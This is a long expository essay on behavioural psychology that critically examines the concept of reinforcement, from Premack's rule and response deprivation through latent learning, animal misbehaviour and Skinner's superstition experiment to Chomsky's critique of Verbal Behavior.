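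The children did not always discover the arrangement on their own. Some manipulators fiddled with the dead pinball machine and ignored the chocolate, while some eaters stood beside the empty dish. If a child made no response for three minutes, the experimenter reminded the child that there were two games. If that failed, he wondered aloud what would happen if the child ate a piece of candy, or played the machine. He stopped prompting once the child had done one and then the other. The prompts may have got some children started, but they seem unlikely to account for nineteen extra chocolates.

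Comparing a chocolate with a turn at pinball is more awkward. A child who ate 30 pieces and played 40 times would count as a manipulator. If Premack had cut the chocolate into pieces half the size, the same child might have eaten 60 and counted as an eater. He saw this and proposed counting in natural units of behaviour, such as one complete sequence of biting, chewing and swallowing. Later he compared activities by the time an animal spends on them, which is why psychologists usually state his rule in terms of probability, saying that a more probable activity reinforces a less probable one.

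In 1962 Premack published an experiment in which running could reinforce drinking, and drinking could reinforce running, in the same rats. He arranged conditions so that the rats spent more time drinking than running at one time and more time running than drinking at another. *The economics of reinforcement*, a Tufts University teaching handout, shows how depriving rats of water changes which activity they prefer. Thirsty rats will run more if running gives them a chance to drink, while rats with plenty of water will drink more if drinking gives them a chance to run.

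Premack's reversal is a problem for anyone who thinks that water is a reinforcer and running is a chore. A follower of Hull could still say that thirst and confinement are two different drives, and that Premack had only changed their strength. His evidence could not rule this out, because he had reversed the roles of water and running by changing what the rats were deprived of.

### Students with a wheel and a bar

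Premack's rule failed with a group of American college students. Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner (1967), in *What Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement*, seated 39 of them, one at a time, in front of a metal bar and a wheel with a handle. For five minutes they could turn the wheel, press the bar, do both or do nothing. For the next five minutes a brake held the wheel, and each press of the bar released it for ten seconds.

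In the free period, 36 of the students had spent more time on the wheel than on the bar. By Premack's rule, the chance to turn the wheel should have made all of them press more. Eisenberger and colleagues divided them into 18 who had pressed the bar a lot when it did nothing and 18 who had hardly touched it. Pressing increased in 14 of the low pressers but in only 7 of the high pressers, no more than expected by chance.

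There was no evidence that the high pressers had tired of the wheel so much that it was no longer the more probable activity. Among the students who failed to increase and whose records were complete enough to check, none had come to prefer the bar by the end of the free period. Allowing for a general decline in bar pressing, which could have hidden a real effect, also made little difference.

Eisenberger and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. Pressing would be reinforced if keeping to the old number of presses gave a student less time with the wheel than before, whichever activity was the more probable. Suppose a student had pressed the bar 20 times in the free period and turned the wheel for 150 seconds. At ten seconds a press, 20 presses would now release the wheel for up to 200 seconds, so this student could carry on as before and lose nothing. A student who had turned the wheel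 for as long but pressed only twice would now get 20 seconds, and would have to press more to get back to 150.

Their second experiment tested this by reversing the arrangement. A new group of 27 students had the same free period, and then had to turn the wheel ten full revolutions for each press of the bar, which did nothing when pressed. For 21 of them, the wheel had been the more probable activity and their usual amount of turning would not earn their usual number of presses. Premack's rule did not predict that they would turn the wheel more, since the bar was the less probable activity. But 16 of the 21 turned it more. The median number of eighth-turns rose from 323 to 695, enough to earn eight presses.

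Students who could not press the bar freely might have turned the wheel more out of boredom. Premack and Premack, in *Increased Eating in Rats Deprived of Running*, had found that rats ate 14.5 grams a day while they had a running wheel and 18.5 grams after they lost it, although running had never depended on eating. Eisenberger and colleagues therefore ran a control experiment in which, after the free period, they simply told 11 students not to press the bar. Eight of them met the same shortfall test used to select the earlier 21. All eight turned the wheel less than before, and their median fell from 226 eighth-turns to 106.

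The students in the second experiment had been told the terms, so they might have taken "ten revolutions for each bar press" as a request to turn the wheel. In a fourth experiment, with a knob and a lever, the researchers did not tell the high-school students about the contingency. The students discovered for themselves that ten movements of the knob unlocked the lever for one. Ten of the 12 students who met the conditions used the knob more, and the median rose from 40.5 movements to 160.

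The researchers had chosen those 12 by leaving out another 12 who had not touched the lever in the second half of the free period. Nearly all of the excluded people used the knob less once the contingency began. Leaving them out was reasonable, since someone who has lost interest in a lever is not short of it. But their loss of interest also shows that a five-minute total can be misleading, because an activity may have a fairly high total even if people have given it up by the end.

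### The condition for response deprivation

Eisenberger and colleagues wrote the condition as an inequality. William Timberlake and James Allison developed it in 1974 into what they called the response-deprivation hypothesis. An activity will increase if

I / C > O_i / O_c

The symbols stand for four amounts:

- I is how much of the required activity the animal must do to earn one opportunity;
- C is how much of the other activity it may then do;
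- O_i is how much of the required activity it does when both are free;
- O_c is how much of the other activity it does when both are free.

The two free amounts, O_i and O_c, are the baseline. An animal that keeps doing the required activity at its baseline level, O_i, earns O_i × C / I of the other activity. The inequality holds exactly when this is less than O_c, the amount the animal would have chosen. The animal can then make up the shortfall only by doing more of the required activity.

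Suppose a rat with free access to water and a wheel drinks for 300 seconds and runs for 100 in a session. The experimenter then requires it to drink for 6 seconds to earn each second of running. Its usual 300 seconds of drinking would now earn only 50 seconds of running, half its usual amount. Here O_i / O_c is 300 / 100, or 3, and I / C is 6 / 1, or 6. Since 6 is greater than 3, running should reinforce drinking, even though the rat spent three times as long drinking as running when both were free.

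If 2 seconds of drinking are enough to earn 1 second of running, I / C is 2. The usual amount of drinking would now earn 150 seconds of running, more than the rat wants, so running should not reinforce drinking. The rat, the water and the wheel are the same, and only the amount of drinking required for each second of running has changed.

The condition also explains why Premack's rule had worked so well. He usually let the animal do one unit of an activity for each unit of the other, so I / C was 1. At that ratio, the rat would run more to earn drinking, because 1 is greater than 100 / 300, but it would not drink more to earn running, because 1 is less than 300 / 100. The more probable activity reinforces the less probable one, as Premack said, but only because of the ratio. If 1 second of running earned 6 seconds of drinking, the rat's usual 100 seconds of running would earn it twice its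 usual 300 seconds of drinking, and drinking would not reinforce running.

The problem of the chocolates disappears too. I and O_i must share a unit, and so must C and O_c, but the two pairs can use different units, so there is no need to compare chocolates with pinball. If the pieces are half the size, C and O_c both double and the prediction stays the same.

Killeen thinks Premack's principle can be saved. When a schedule holds an activity below its usual level, the animal becomes more likely to do it as soon as it gets the chance, so the reinforcing activity is still the more probable one at that moment. This may be true, but it gives up the advantage of Premack's original rule, that the probabilities could be measured before the contingency began. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, argued that the revised versions of Premack's rule either predict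 the wrong results or just restate response deprivation.

### The same activity as reward, punishment or neither

The experiments with students were short, and a person in a laboratory may well try to please the experimenter. In *Reversibility of reinforcement between eating and running by schedule changes*, Timberlake and Wozny (1979) tested the idea on nine female rats in many daily 20-minute sessions. The rats had to run to eat in one condition and eat to run in the other. The requirements were high enough that a rat doing its usual amount of the required activity would get only a third of its usual amount of the other.

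The rats ran more to earn food and ate more to earn running. Timberlake and Wozny kept them at about 90% of their normal weight throughout, so a change in hunger could not explain the reversal, as it might for Premack's rats. They also checked whether losing access to one activity was enough to increase the other. In one control condition, they gave the rats as much food or running as they had been earning, without requiring the other activity. In another, they also matched the times at which it became available. In both conditions, the rats did less of the previously required activity than when they had to do it to earn the other.

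If an activity reinforces when people get less of it than they would choose, it might punish when they get more. Heth and Warren (1978), in *Response deprivation and response satiation as determinants of instrumental performance*, tested this with 16 students, who could press one button for five seconds of coloured lights and another for five seconds of music, Terry Riley's *In C*. The students chose a fair amount of each. Heth and Warren then disconnected the music button, so that students could get music only by turning on the lights. Each five seconds of light brought half of the students one second of music, much less than they had been choosing, and brought the other half fifteen seconds.

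The same music worked as a reward for the students who got too little of it and as a punishment for those who got too much. All eight students in the first group turned on the lights for longer, on average 159 seconds instead of 75, and all eight in the second group turned them on for less time, 37 seconds instead of 81. Some of the second group's drop was unavoidable, because fifteen seconds of music after every flash left room for only 60 seconds of light in the four-minute period. Heth and Warren therefore recalculated the time with the lights on as a share of the time without music. The share still rose from 60% to 77% in the first group and fell from 58% to 31% in the second.

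Teachers can also use the rule. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan describe a study in which schoolchildren much preferred colouring to arithmetic. When the researchers restricted arithmetic enough, the children did more colouring to gain access to it.

These results weaken the charge of circularity. An experimenter can measure two activities while both are freely available, set how much of one is required for access to the other, and predict whether one of them will increase, stay the same or fall. The prediction does not use the change in behaviour it is meant to explain, and it can be wrong. Premack's rule did fail, though critics of reinforcement don't usually acknowledge that such a rule can.

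But the same results count against the idea that reinforcers are a fixed class of things, and so against Meehl's trans-situational reinforcers. If arithmetic reinforces colouring under one schedule and not under another, whether arithmetic is a reinforcer depends on the child, the other activity and the schedule. Meehl's Weak Law then holds only in special cases, though one of them is very common. A rat that has not eaten for a day would eat far more than any ordinary schedule allows, so food will reinforce almost anything the rat can do. This is why psychologists could rely on food for decades without noticing that it was not inherently a reinforcer.

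Food also has to be scarce in the experiment itself. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan report Premack's finding that drinking did not reinforce running, even in thirsty rats, when the contingency kept the two activities in the proportion the rats had chosen. Drinking still followed running, as Skinner's account requires, but the contingency did not leave the rats short of anything.

### Where the rule runs out

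Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan acknowledged that the rule sometimes predicts reinforcement that does not occur and sometimes misses reinforcement that does. One reason is that people and animals have more than two things to do. If someone has to sew to read novels, the rule predicts more sewing, but the person may read history instead. Another is that shortages seem to count only over short periods. Rats do not appear to keep track of them over much more than 16 minutes, so a rat may not work for water merely because its total for the day will be low. The rule also predicts only the direction of a change. The rat in our example would need 600 seconds of drinking to earn all its usual running, but the rule does not predict how close to 600 it will get.

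The baseline is a weak point too. It takes time to measure and holds only for the conditions in which it was measured, so teachers and therapists tend to guess. Reward can also change the baseline, since people sometimes do less of an activity of their own accord after being paid for it for a while. And some reinforcers, such as music or electrical stimulation of the brain, involve hardly any activity to measure. Heth and Warren dealt with this by giving students a button for the music and measuring how much they chose to hear. That is a sensible measure, but a student who keeps pressing the button is already behaving as if music were a reinforcer. With reinforcers like these, the experimenter has in effect tried the event on one response to predict its effect on another, much as Meehl recommended.

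Baum's more general objection applies to Premack as well as to Timberlake and Allison. Both accounts start from how much an animal eats, drinks, runs and presses levers when it is free to choose, but neither explains why it eats and drinks more than it runs or presses levers. He argues that food deprivation is not a sufficient explanation, because one can still ask why going without food has this effect on animals. His evolutionary answer is that animals for which food, water, mates and predators were unimportant left fewer descendants, so the animals alive today respond strongly to such things. More recently, according to de Haan and Simon, Borgstede and Eggert have shown that a version of the law of effect modelled on natural selection can account for response deprivation.

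Baum is right that the baselines need an explanation, but a prediction can be sound without one. People predicted the tides from tables long before Newton explained them. An evolutionary explanation wouldn't replace the measurements either. It may explain why rats drink at all, but not whether a particular rat will drink more on a given afternoon if drinking earns it a turn in the wheel. To predict that, someone still has to measure how much the rat drinks and runs when it can do both freely.

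## Which findings count against reinforcement, and what would replace it?

You can use the response-deprivation rule without knowing what a reinforcer does to an animal. Thorndike, Hull and Skinner all thought that a reinforcer strengthens what the animal has just done. Hull also thought that animals learn nothing without reinforcement, and most experimenters assumed that a good reinforcer would work on any response an animal could learn. Experiments between 1929 and 1971 seriously undermined each of these claims, though not the observation that hungry rats press levers for food.

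### Learning a maze without food

In Blodgett's latent learning experiment, published in 1929, three groups of hungry rats ran a six-unit maze at Berkeley once a day. Each entry into a blind alley counted as an error. The first group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell from the start. The second group found no food there for six days and ate in their home cages about two hours after each run. Their errors hardly fell. On the seventh day they found food in the maze, and over the next few days their errors dropped sharply. The third group first found food on the third day and improved just as suddenly. If the second and third groups had only begun to learn when the food appeared, they should have improved as slowly as the first group did in its first days.

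Tolman and his colleague Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with larger groups and a longer maze of 14 T-shaped units. *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure from Macmillan, plots the rats' errors over 17 days. Rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, and rats that never found any improved only a little. A third group found no food until day 11. Its errors fell sharply on day 12, after a single feeding. This group caught up with the rats that had always found food, and *Tell me why*, a recent paper on memory, reports that it ran the maze faster than those rats.

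Tolman thought that rats build up something like a map of the maze as they wander, and that food gives them a reason to use it. He wrote that, on the rival theory, a rat's brain would work like a telephone exchange, connecting incoming signals to outgoing movements. Historians often treat his idea of cognitive maps as his break with behaviourism. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, thinks this reads later psychology into the idea and badly distorts what he meant. A behaviourist can reject the claim that learning needs reinforcement.

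The sudden drop refutes any theory in which an animal's performance shows everything it has learned so far and learning requires a substantial reward. Hull's 1943 system was close to such a theory, because the size of the reward limited how strong a habit could become. By 1952 he had revised it so that habit strength depended on the number of reinforced trials, while the size of the reward affected how vigorously the animal used the habit.

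The latent learning experiments don't count against Skinner, because he never held that all learning needs reinforcement. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined 48 introductory psychology textbooks published since 1948 and found that they often attributed that view to him. They also often presented the experiments as unequivocal proof that learning needs no reinforcement, which Jensen considers another mistake.

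### When a rescue is legitimate

Jensen has a point about the proof. As Meehl noted, Blodgett's rats improved only after a feeding, so the result does not refute Meehl's Strong Law. The law's defenders could also reasonably look for a reinforcer in the days without food. When astronomers found Uranus off course, they supposed that an unknown planet was pulling it, worked out where the planet must be, and so found Neptune. The supposition was worth making because they could use it to decide where to point a telescope. Supposing a hidden reinforcer is also worthwhile if it leads someone to predict a result that they would not otherwise have expected and that might not occur.

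One candidate is release from the maze, which *Tell me why* calls a small reward. The experimenter lifted each rat out when it reached the end, which would explain why the rats that never found food improved slightly. It also implies that rats lifted out somewhere else should learn less about the way to the end. This matters for experiments in which exploration always stops at the same place. In one group that Karn and Munn studied, rats explored a maze for five days, and each trial ended when a rat reached the empty spot where food would later be. These rats could have learned the layout, or release could have rewarded them for going to that spot. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) reports that the kind of earlier exposure significantly affected how the rats in Karn and Munn's five groups later learned for a reward.

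Another candidate is an exploratory drive. Premack's monkey gives it some independent support, because it pressed a lever that gave no reward most often after the longest gaps between tests. Curiosity might also explain why rats kept running through a maze without being fed there. But a rat can satisfy its curiosity in a blind alley at least as well as on the correct path, so if satisfying curiosity reinforced behaviour, it should have reinforced the rats' errors too.

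The third defence of reinforcement is Meehl's suggestion to followers of Hull that slight early reinforcement makes later learning faster. This fits Blodgett's curves, but the fit is weak evidence because someone who had just seen the curves would almost certainly have chosen an assumption that fit them. To justify the assumption, Hull's followers would have to specify how much faster the learning becomes, and the figure would have to hold for other animals and other weak rewards.

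An experiment by Kenneth Spence, who was Hull's closest ally, and Ronald Lippitt was harder to reconcile with the Strong Law. They used a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. Their rats were neither hungry nor thirsty. Each rat ran four times a day for seven days, twice to each side, and after every run Spence and Lippitt put it in a cage with other rats. Then they deprived half of the rats of food and the other half of water. On the first test, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty ones went right more often than left.

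No feeding came between the training and this choice, so Meehl's point about Blodgett does not apply. The company of other rats may have rewarded running, but it followed left and right turns equally. Perhaps the sight of food was a secondary reinforcer, but then it should have strengthened left turns in all the rats, including those that were later thirsty. However, in an experiment Spence and Lippitt published in 1946, rats trained while thirsty did not switch to the food side when they first became hungry. Animals evidently do not learn about everything they pass. But the Strong Law is a claim about all learning, so one reliable exception is enough to refute it.

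### Coins and sweet water

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, trained animals for shows and advertisements, using food as the reinforcer. Their 1961 paper "The Misbehavior of Organisms", whose title plays on Skinner's book *The Behavior of Organisms*, describes a series of failures. They had taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it in a metal box for food. When they required two coins, the raccoon would not let go of them. It rubbed them together, dipped them into the box and pulled them out, sometimes for minutes.

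The Brelands trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" a few feet away. The pigs learned this easily and did it well for weeks. Then they began to drop the coin on the way, push it along the ground with their snouts, toss it in the air and push it again. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. When the Brelands made the pigs hungrier, the rooting got worse. They had similar trouble with chickens, which Baum says scratched at the ground where they were to be fed.

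A defender of Meehl's Weak Law cannot call carrying coins unlearnable, since the pigs had already learned it. The defender could more plausibly say that a stronger response competed with carrying. Anyone could have predicted such competition for Meehl's cat and the raw liver, but the pigs are a harder case for the law because a wooden coin is not food, and the rooting grew during training even though it delayed the meal. If food most strengthens the behaviour it follows most closely, prompt delivery of the coin should have become stronger than rooting.

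A defender can reply that the coin had become a signal for food, much like Pavlov's metronome, and so brought out what the animal naturally does with food. This is a good reply because it predicts that pigs will root, that raccoons will rub, and that hunger will make both worse, and one can learn how each species feeds without training it. A similar explanation may also apply to the shrinking licks of Thorndike's cats in box Z. But the reply adds a second process that can overpower strengthening by consequences. A trainer can then no longer rely on food to strengthen every response an animal can learn, and has to know how that animal naturally behaves.

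Animals hardly learn some combinations of signal and consequence at all. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click with every lick. They then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or a poison, and gave others electric shocks. Afterwards they tested the flavour separately from the light and click. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavoured water but readily drank plain water that came with the light and click. The shocked rats did the opposite.

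This design leaves few other explanations for the result. The sick rats learned about the flavour and the shocked rats learned about the light and click, so rats could notice all of these signals, and both illness and shock were strong enough to teach them something. Garcia and Koelling, with their colleague Frank Ervin, also found that rats would learn to avoid a taste when illness followed more than an hour later, far beyond the five hundred seconds at which Thorndike had expected learning to fail.

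Garcia and Koelling studied unpleasant events and the cues that precede them. Meehl's Weak Law is about reinforcers and responses, so their result does not strictly refute it, but it undermines the reason for expecting the law to be true, which was that what works in one combination usually works in others. The rats could learn about both kinds of cue and from both kinds of event, yet only two of the four combinations worked well. The results do follow a pattern, as Meehl hoped any exceptions would. Illness usually comes from something eaten, and pain on the skin usually does not. Thorndike's vague principle of "belongingness" was an early attempt to express the same idea.

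### What the pigeon was doing when the food came

Skinner's view that a reinforcer must always strengthen something rested partly on an experiment he published in 1948. He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a food hopper swung into reach for a few seconds at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six of his eight birds developed odd habits, which he called superstition. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner thought the food strengthened whatever movement each bird happened to be making when it came, so that the bird was more likely to be making that movement at the next feeding and have it strengthened again.

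Skinner did not control which movement came before the food. His only evidence that the food had strengthened a movement was that the movement increased. This reasoning is circular, and Postman had complained of such explanations a year earlier. William Timberlake, quoted in *On the “Strength” of Behavior* (Simon, Bernardy and Cowie, 2020), found Skinner's account "uncomfortably similar" to the mental causes that Skinner had criticised so well in other people's explanations.

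John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded what pigeons did from second to second between feedings. Activities such as turning or flapping the wings tended to come early in the interval and stop before the food arrived. In the last few seconds almost every bird pecked, though nothing required it to. In early sessions, the birds had more often had their heads in the food opening than been pecking when the food came. On Skinner's account they should have gone on doing that, but pecking displaced it.

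Rats show a similar pattern. Baum reproduces records of a hungry rat that got food every 30 seconds. It drank and ran early in each interval and stopped both well before the next pellet. He concedes that strengthening could be defended in two ways. First, food might weakly strengthen drinking despite the delay. But if strengthening fades with delay, food should strengthen whatever the rat does late in the interval more than it strengthens drinking, and it is hard to see why the rat would keep drinking. Second, each feeding might arouse the animal, and the arousal might drive the early activities, as Peter Killeen proposed in 1994. Baum dislikes this explanation because nobody observes the arousal. It is still better than the first, since an experimenter can feed an animal once and see whether it becomes more active and then calms down. But it does not save Skinner's explanation, because food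 would then be producing the activity that comes after it.

Thorndike thought that a satisfier works on whatever is nearby, "much as sunlight acts upon plants". His best evidence came from people who guessed a number for each word in a long list and heard "Right" or "Wrong" after each guess. They tended to repeat their right guesses, but also the wrong guesses next to a right one in the list. He called this the spread of effect. Postman describes how later findings undermined this evidence. Jenkins and Sheffield found that people repeated neighbouring errors only when they also repeated the right guess. People have habits in guessing, such as following a 3 with a 7, so someone who repeats the 3 will tend to repeat the 7.

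Wallach and Henle made a simpler change by telling people that the task was a test of extra-sensory perception and that a number which was right this time might not be right next time. People still heard "Right" after some of their guesses, but they did not repeat those guesses any more often than the ones called wrong. They began to repeat the right guesses when Wallach and Henle told them that the right answers would stay the same. The reward followed the response just as closely in both cases, but only in the second could people use it to predict what would be right on the next trial.

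### Reward as information

Tolman had taken this view of reward for some time. He and two colleagues, Hall and Bretnall, published what they called a disproof of the law of effect. They marked people's correct responses with a sound and an electric shock. If annoying consequences weaken responses, the shock should have slowed the learning, but Postman reports that it had no significant effect. People who were shocked for wrong responses learned more slowly than people who heard only the sound. Muenzinger even found that rats learned a maze faster if they got a shock after each correct turn. Tolman and his colleagues thought that events such as a sound or a shock simply make a response stand out.

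Timothy Shahan argued in 2017 that animals use presses, lights and places as information about when and where to expect food, and that this information guides their behaviour. On his account, a pellet does not strengthen the press that came before it. A contingency can then be measured by how much a press reduces uncertainty about when the next pellet will come. Earlier experimenters could not separate information from reward because, as Postman observed, something meant as mere information may please the person who receives it, and something meant as a reward may be informative. Shahan's approach avoids this problem because the statistical relation between presses and pellets can be calculated without deciding how the rat feels about either.

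But information alone cannot explain what an animal does. Blodgett's unfed rats had plenty of information about the maze and made little use of it until there was food at the end. A theory of what an animal knows also needs an account of what it will go after, and that brings back a good part of what reinforcement was supposed to explain.

### Induction and selection

Baum would replace reinforcement with induction. He calls food, mates, predators and injuries "phylogenetically important events" because they affected survival and reproduction while the species was evolving. When such an event occurs in a place, it induces activities connected with it. Food makes pigeons peck, and a shock makes rats aggressive. Unlike a reflex, an induced activity need not come straight after the event. An animal's time is limited, so if food induces more pecking, the bird must do less of something else.

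On this account, a contingency has two effects. First, it pairs food with lever pressing, which makes pressing one of the activities that food induces. Baum cites an experiment by Shapiro in which a dog that pressed a lever for food salivated whenever it pressed. Second, the contingency limits how much food the animal can get. If every tenth press brings a pellet, a rat that presses twice as fast eats twice as much, but if a pellet becomes available only once a minute, pressing faster brings hardly any more. Animals press faster under the first arrangement, and Baum thinks this difference in limits explains why.

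The best evidence that Baum's account is more than a new vocabulary comes from rats whose lever has stopped producing food. When an experimenter disconnects the dispenser, a rat gradually stops pressing, but it starts again if the experimenter gives it a few free pellets. The pellets come before the renewed pressing, so they cannot have strengthened it by following it. A believer in strengthening can reasonably say that pellets had become a signal that pressing would work, but that is already close to Baum's view.

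Baum weakens his case by describing strengthening and his own view as rival paradigms that no experiment can decide between. A particular theory within either may fail a test, he writes, but someone can always invent another, so he prefers his own paradigm because its explanations are more plausible and elegant. If critics were right to object that defenders of reinforcement can always find another reinforcer, they should object to this too. The work on misbehaving pigs and free food does not depend on his view of paradigms, however. It supports particular claims about induction that other experiments could refute.

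de Haan and Simon want to replace strengthening with selection. They use a model by Matthias Borgstede and Frank Eggert, which treats an animal's behaviour a little like a population in which some variants become more common than others. Its central equation is adapted from one that George Price devised for evolution:

Δb = β × Cov(b, p) + δ

Here Δb is the change in the average amount of a behaviour, such as pressing. Cov(b, p) is the covariance between the amount of that behaviour and the amount of p, which is something that predicts survival and reproduction, such as food. The slope β is how strongly food predicts fitness, and δ is any change that comes from elsewhere. The covariance is positive if the rat tends to get more food in the periods when it presses more, and pressing then increases if δ is zero. If food arrives just as often whether or not the rat presses, the covariance is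 zero and the food should not increase pressing, however many presses it follows.

The equation has no term for response strength, and it accounts for the behaviour of Skinner's pigeons better than accidental strengthening does. But δ covers everything that the first part leaves out, so unless δ is specified, the equation holds whatever the rat does. As with the definition of force, a psychologist cannot predict from the equation alone what will increase pressing. The model makes a prediction only when someone specifies what p is and how large δ will be.

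Killeen and his colleague Kenneth Jacobs keep the word "reinforcer" but change what it applies to. In their 2017 paper, "Coal Is Not Black, Snow Is Not White, Food Is Not a Reinforcer", they conclude that being a reinforcer is a relation between an animal in a certain state and what its surroundings allow it to do. Snow looks white in daylight to creatures with eyes like ours, and food likewise reinforces when an animal is disposed to eat it and has the opportunity. This is hard to deny after Premack's reversals, but it is a modest claim because the relation still has to be worked out case by case.

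### Is response strength worth keeping?

David Palmer is the most explicit defender of response strength among behaviour analysts. He thinks it is needed to explain behaviour that appears suddenly, or that has not appeared yet. For example, people recognise the word "robin" faster if they have just seen the word "bird". Someone asked to name a famous man may not think of Darwin, but may if they also hear "natural selection". Palmer argues that each cue strengthens a response that is still below the threshold for occurring, and that many such responses compete and the strongest one occurs.

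Simon and colleagues think this confuses two kinds of concept. Electrical resistance is defined completely by measurements of voltage and current, whereas Neptune was an object that might or might not have existed. Palmer sometimes treats strength like resistance, as a summary of the conditions that control behaviour, and sometimes like Neptune, as something in the nervous system that better equipment might detect. They also doubt that "strength" has a single meaning even for observable behaviour. If yelling is strong and whispering is weak, they ask whether whispering to a neighbour through a whole lecture is stronger or weaker than yelling out one answer in four years at university.

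According to de Haan and Simon, Palmer concedes that strength is an imprecise term and that, with present technology, it plays no role in the experimental analysis of behaviour. But his examples suggest a way to give the idea some content. Suppose a psychologist measured how often people say "Darwin" after each of two cues alone, then used a fixed rule for adding strengths to predict how often they would say it after both. If one rule worked for many words and many pairs of cues, the concept of strength would allow predictions that a list of response rates does not, but it would add nothing if every pair needed its own rule.

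Simon and colleagues have another objection, which a better measure would not answer. Palmer's examples come from ordinary remembering and talking, and he doesn't say in any of them what reinforcement the person had received. An experimenter recorded every feeding of the rats in a maze, but nobody has such a record for the person who says "Darwin".

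## Does the concept explain anything outside the laboratory?

Skinner tried to explain ordinary talk without any such record. His book *Verbal Behavior* (1957) took him more than twenty years, on and off. According to *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Palmer, 2006), it began over drinks in 1934, when the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead challenged him to account for the sentence "No black scorpion is falling upon this table". This was difficult because a behaviourist would like to trace a remark to something in the speaker's surroundings, and no scorpion was present. Skinner began outlining an answer that night.

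Skinner held that the principles he had found with rats and pigeons apply to human speech without serious modification. On this view, predicting what people will say requires knowing their present surroundings and history of reinforcement, but hardly anything about how their minds or brains work. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) argued that if words such as "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" keep their laboratory meanings, they apply to almost nothing that people say. If Skinner stretches the meanings until they apply to everything, Chomsky argued, he is only rewording what everyone already says about wants, likes and beliefs.

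### What Chomsky accepted

Chomsky called Skinner's definition of a reinforcing stimulus "perfectly appropriate" for studying schedules, the rules by which an experimenter hands out food, such as one pellet for every tenth press of a lever. An experimenter with a hungry rat already knows that pellets will reinforce, and can compare schedules. Outside the laboratory, he thought, the definition is useless unless someone can specify which events reinforce, and when. He added in a footnote that the same event may reinforce, punish or go unnoticed, depending on the arrangement. Heth and Warren later found this to be true of music.

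Chomsky then considered two claims. One is that reinforcement is sufficient for learning, since a response grows stronger when a reinforcing stimulus follows it. He called this a tautology. Postman had made the same complaint earlier, and Meehl's answer still holds, because something known to strengthen one response can help explain why another grows stronger.

The other claim is that reinforcement is necessary for people to learn to talk and to go on talking. A child who learned a word without any reinforcer would refute this, but Chomsky argued that Skinner counted so many things as reinforcers that no such child could ever be found. There are always things that accompany behaviour, he wrote, and "whatever they are, we can call them reinforcement".

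### Reinforcers that nobody delivers

One of Skinner's examples is a small child who imitates the sounds of aeroplanes and streetcars. Nobody rewards the child for this, so Skinner supposed that producing the right sound reinforces the child automatically. Chomsky replied that one could equally say that a bird "is instinctively reinforced" by building its nest in a certain way, which adds nothing to saying that it builds that way by instinct.

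The aeroplane example is better than he allowed, though, because it can be tested. If hearing a good imitation strengthens the noises, a child wearing headphones that block the sound should make fewer of them. The child should also press a button that plays a recording of an aeroplane. Meehl had proposed the same kind of test for a rat whose right turns seemed to reinforce themselves. But Skinner chose to leave all laboratory experiments out of the book, and without a test the only evidence that the sound is reinforcing is that the child keeps making it.

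Skinner's example of the writer is harder to defend. He thought that a writer may get little immediate reinforcement but a great deal in total, because the work can reach readers centuries later. But a reader in 2257 cannot strengthen anything that a writer did in 1957. One could say that praise for earlier work kept the writer going, but that is a claim about the writer's past, and some people write for years without praise. One could also say that imagining future readers reinforces the writing, but imagining is a private event, and our only evidence of it is the writing or what the writer tells us.

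In other examples there is no event. Skinner wrote that people may find it reinforcing to "hear" their own name when nobody has said it, or to describe circumstances that would be reinforcing if they arose. He also described thinking as behaviour that is reinforcing because it affects the person who does it. Chomsky objected that, by this definition, cutting one's finger would be reinforcing and would count as thinking.

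In most of these cases we would normally say that the person wants, likes or hopes for something. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become a cover term for "X wants Y", "X likes Y" or "X wishes that Y were the case". The cover term is worse than the phrases it replaces because it hides the differences between them. The child enjoys a noise happening now, while the writer hopes for readers he will never meet. Another of Skinner's examples is a person who publishes a result that upsets a rival's theory, and someone might want very much to do that and then take no pleasure in it.

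Chomsky made the same argument about requests. Skinner explained "Pass the salt" as a response that salt has reinforced in the past and that depends on some relevant deprivation. For a rat, deprivation means hours without food or water. But anyone at a dinner table has gone without countless things for some time, and we pick out salt only because the speaker asked for it. It is even hard to say what someone who says "Let me fix it" has been deprived of. Skinner also held that people respond properly to a threat if the response has ended similar threats before and if injury has followed such threats. Chomsky observed that, on this account, it seems nobody could respond properly to "Your money or your life" without having been killed before.

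People surely do generalise from milder threats, as a defender could answer, but someone has to specify how. People who have never met a robber understand the demand because of what the words mean.

### What children pick up

Chomsky thought the claim that reinforcement is necessary was false if Skinner meant it literally. Besides the latent learning experiments, he cited songbirds that learn features of their species' song before they can sing it. Children of immigrants often learn a new language from other children in the street and speak it perfectly, while their parents try much harder and struggle. Children also pick up words from television, which does not respond to what they say. Chomsky found no support for the idea that parents must shape a child's speech slowly and carefully.

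*How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, a later review, concedes that Skinner overstated his case. It also reports the common argument against him that parents do not consistently tell children whether their sentences are grammatical, and that children often ignore them when they do. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a child who asks for juice and gets it has had a consequence, whatever the parent thinks of the grammar. Testing whether being understood shapes grammar would mean checking whether children give up the forms that fail and keep those that work. If they also give up "goed" for "went", although everyone understood "goed", being understood cannot explain the change.

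### What counts as one response?

In a lever box, a response is anything that closes the switch, whether the rat uses a paw or its nose. The experimenter decides this when building the box, and can then count responses. Chomsky complained that nobody had decided what counts as a response in speech. Skinner's unit, the "verbal operant", was a class of responses of identifiable form that depend on one or more controlling variables. But he gave no method for discovering the variables in a particular case, for finding where one unit stops and the next begins, or for judging how similar two remarks must be to count as the same response.

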